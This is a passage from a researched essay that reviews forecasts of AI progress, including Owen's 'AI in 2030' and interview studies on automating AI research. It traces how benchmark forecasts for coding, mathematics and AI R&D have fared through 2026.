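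A larger study came a year after Owen's. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

Their answers support the order Owen's participants expected. Seventeen described AI first becoming very good at coding, then working more independently, and eventually making discoveries. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, a similar proportion to the three out of eight in Owen's study.

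The researchers in 2025 expected automation to go further than Owen's participants had. Most of Owen's participants pictured a better coding assistant, while many of the 2025 researchers discussed AI that could run the whole research loop. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Four used the length of tasks AI can complete to measure progress, and expected that length to grow from one or two hours to 40 or more. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

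Some of this difference comes from who took part and what they were asked. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. They also set no five-year limit, so their 17 cannot be compared directly with Owen's two extreme optimists. Opinions also differed by workplace, with researchers at leading companies mostly seeing a clear path to automating AI research and academics more often seeing major obstacles. The company researchers had watched AI improve from the inside, but their employers also benefit from high expectations.

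Some people inside the companies have since predicted more automation. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Even P7's scenario for 2029 still had people giving the instructions.

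## What did Owen forecast for 2030, and what has happened since?

In September 2025, Owen used both earlier studies in a much broader forecast, published in full as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, though Epoch AI states that the conclusions are the authors' own. Owen asked how AI would develop if existing trends continued, and what it could then do for four fields: software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

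### From more compute to a forecast

Owen's argument starts with training compute, which had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it kept growing fourfold a year, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Owen compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

He then considered what might stop the growth. The computing cluster for such a model would cost about $200 billion and need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a large city. Developers might use up public human-written text by about 2027, although they could also train on other kinds of data, including AI-generated data. Owen thought developers could overcome all these obstacles before 2030 if investors kept paying.

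Owen also estimated what AI might be worth, since investors would want a return. People can do about a third of US work tasks remotely, and in his model, doubling output in a tenth of those tasks would raise GDP by 1–2%. AI companies' revenue had been tripling every year, fast enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. It has since grown faster, with the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rising from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI.

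Owen used the 2024 benchmark study to link compute to abilities, citing it for the claim that once models begin to improve on a task, they usually keep improving predictably with more compute. The interviews shaped the chapter on software engineering, where he repeated the participants' expectation that AI would take over implementation before planning. He also discussed three of their worries: cost, reliability and open-ended problems. He thought cost was unlikely to be a lasting problem, because the price of a given level of ability was falling at least tenfold a year, but he was less sure about the other two.

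For each benchmark, Owen kept only the scores of models that were plausibly the best when they came out. He rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 1, then fitted an S-curve to score against date. The formula doesn't include compute, but the growth in compute is a reason to expect the curve to continue. Pimpale and colleagues had also got their best predictions from release dates.

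On a simple S-curve, the odds of a right answer grow by the same factor every year. If the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. They reach 4:1, or 80%, after a second year and 16:1, or 94%, after a third. A benchmark with middling scores can therefore be only a couple of years from being solved. Owen drew 90% prediction bands around his curves but warned that the real uncertainty was larger.

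### What Owen expected

The main benchmark forecasts were:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in existing Python programs | Solved in 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Improve machine learning code, in tasks that take a person about eight hours | Solved in 2027 |
| FrontierMath | Answer very hard mathematics questions whose answers a computer can check | Solved as early as 2027 |
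| PoseBusters | Predict how a small molecule fits onto a protein | Solved in the next few years |
| ProtocolQA | Answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | Solved by 2030, with large uncertainty |

Owen described these forecasts as a minimum, because they cover only abilities that someone was already measuring. He also expected the effects to reach software sooner than medicine, because software is quick to check and cheap to fix, whereas a new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval. Most drugs approved in 2030 would therefore already have been in trials in 2025.

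Owen forecast that AI assistants would raise researchers' day-to-day productivity outside the laboratory by at least 10–20%. He based this on trials in which programmers used Copilot from late 2023. Six of seven studies found gains of 20–70%, but the seventh, arguably the most rigorous, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%. Owen was almost certain that scientists would have assistants as good as the coding assistants of 2025. He was less certain of the 10–20% gain, and thought it could be larger.

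### How the dated forecasts have fared

Owen's SWE-bench forecast has nominally come true. The best score was around 70% when he wrote and 80.9% at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, according to van Weelie's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

But by then the score was a much less reliable measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, stopped reporting results on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, OpenAI's engineers had examined 138 problems, out of 500, that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests rejected working solutions, including one that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. Second, every leading model OpenAI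 tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so the models must have seen them in training.

These figures allow a rough check on the 95% score, though OpenAI did not make this calculation itself. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. To reach 95%, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of them. OpenAI considered such problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, which suggests that memory of the solutions helped. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

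Models have still improved at programming, but newer tests leave more room for improvement. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement, and 29.3% on FrontierCode. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. That was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

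The deadline for Owen's RE-Bench forecast is still a year away. The benchmark has seven machine learning problems, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Models can score above 1, and nobody knows the highest possible score, so Owen counted 1.5 as 100%.

The best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025, or from 41% to 75% on Owen's scale. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 93% at the end of 2026 and 98% a year later, in line with his forecast. This projection is rough because the 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems.

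Comparable scores for newer models are scarce. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but it records only whether each attempt passed. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that scored 1.13, has a success rate of 35% there, so these rates can't easily be converted into comparable scores.

Scores on FrontierMath have risen faster than Owen's curve. The curve reached 70% in the first half of 2026, which looked steep in October 2025, when the best single run had scored 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs from various models. Together, those runs had solved 57% of the problems, so models could get most of the way to 70% just by becoming more reliable.

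In June 2026 Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on a separate set of the hardest problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The comparison with the old curve is not exact, because that month Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. Correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores were probably too low. But the corrections can't explain all of the progress, since an Anthropic model from late 2025 had scored below 10% on the hardest set, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 of the 43 problems that remain in that set.

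The productivity forecast is the hardest to check. The technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains far above 10–20%, but they estimated those gains themselves. Owen's forecast was also meant to cover mathematicians and theoretical biologists, and the survey provides little evidence about them.

### A task with no trend to extend

Owen declined to forecast when AI would reach general intelligence, which he defined as the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. He gave two main reasons. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, so a model could solve them all and still fall short of an expert. And AI was not yet improving on some tasks, so there was no trend to extrapolate. It was also unclear how much compute general intelligence would need, since estimates based on the human brain and on evolution were very different.

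His example of a task without progress was to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem", for which no systematic benchmark existed. Owen thought it plausible that AI would manage this before 2030, but his baseline forecast was that AI would help mathematicians by developing sketches of arguments, finding relevant results and turning informal proofs into ones that a computer can check. Some mathematicians expected more eventually, including Fields Medalist Richard Borcherds, who guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years.

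AI was proving major theorems within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Other researchers dispute who deserves credit for the method. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

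This does not contradict Owen's predictions, since he gave no date and considered an early success possible. But anyone who used his baseline to plan for mathematics in 2026 would have prepared for better assistants and missed the most important change. His method could not have predicted this change because it extrapolates from early progress, and there weren't even any scores for proving theorems.

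Other evidence could have helped. Owen himself noted that mathematics needs no physical experiments, that developers can generate many training problems, and that a model's unreliability matters less when a computer can check its proofs. These are reasons to expect fast progress in mathematics, but a curve fitted to scores and dates leaves them out. FrontierMath scores were also rising quickly before the Navier–Stokes result, which gave some warning. But mathematicians had disagreed about how closely the benchmark resembled their work, so it was hard to know what a high score would mean.

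A forecast limited to measurable progress is therefore most useful as a lower bound. It can be far too low for abilities that nobody has a good test for, and an ability without a forecast date may still be close. SWE-bench shows that the forecast can also be too high when scores rise partly because models have seen the answers.

### What AI can do in AI research

Owen said that automating AI R&D was one way progress could outpace his projections. Enough evidence already exists to compare with what his interviewees expected by 2029.

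Agents can now work alone for longer than they could when Owen wrote. He cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a 2026 update put the doubling time for recent models at about four months. METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

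The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so this does not mean that AI does 46% of the research.

Results also varied by type of work, much as Owen's interviews suggested. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which Owen had classed as easier to automate, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. The latter resembles making code fit for large-scale use, where Owen had found the prospects for automation unclear.

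Agents often still need human help with longer tasks. In figures that OpenAI released in September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention (Gear Live, 2026). The same release showed agents putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures effort, and an agent can spend a day on an experiment that produces no useful findings. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

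The interviewees had expected AI to automate coding first and research decisions much later. Jaffe and Sherburn tested one kind of research decision in *TasteVal* (October 2026). A model had to design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

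This result is surprising for anyone who expected AI to remain a programming assistant. It also bears on an obstacle the interviewees raised, the scarcity of computing power for experiments. A model that learns more from each experiment can speed up research even when it can't run more of them. But the researchers who set up the test had already chosen the problems, so the test didn't cover choosing a research direction, which Owen's participants thought would be harder to automate.

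Other tests show weaknesses in this broader kind of judgement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes one in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did substantial engineering over six days, but experts rejected both papers it wrote.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and found similar problems. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to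 better work by people, a serious fault in an agent that has to decide whether its work is finished.

The benchmarks in Owen's forecast would not reveal most of these faults. RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas a researcher at a leading company may have to coordinate several projects and deal with a million lines of code. In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore proposed a list of what AI R&D consists of. They warned that without such a list, forecasters risk extending whichever trend is easiest to measure. Owen gave feedback on the list.

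The list contains over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. Owen's interview study had a single entry for watching training runs, while the new list separates spotting problems from fixing them. The team split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They also listed decisions that require judgement separately, such as whether to use a promising training method at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

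Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. The ratings are the team's own judgements. Some tasks may also disappear instead of being automated; for example, AI systems might not need to write memos to each other. If researchers repeated the ratings regularly, forecasters could track how much of the work AI does, but they would still need to know which tasks AI must take over before research speeds up sharply.
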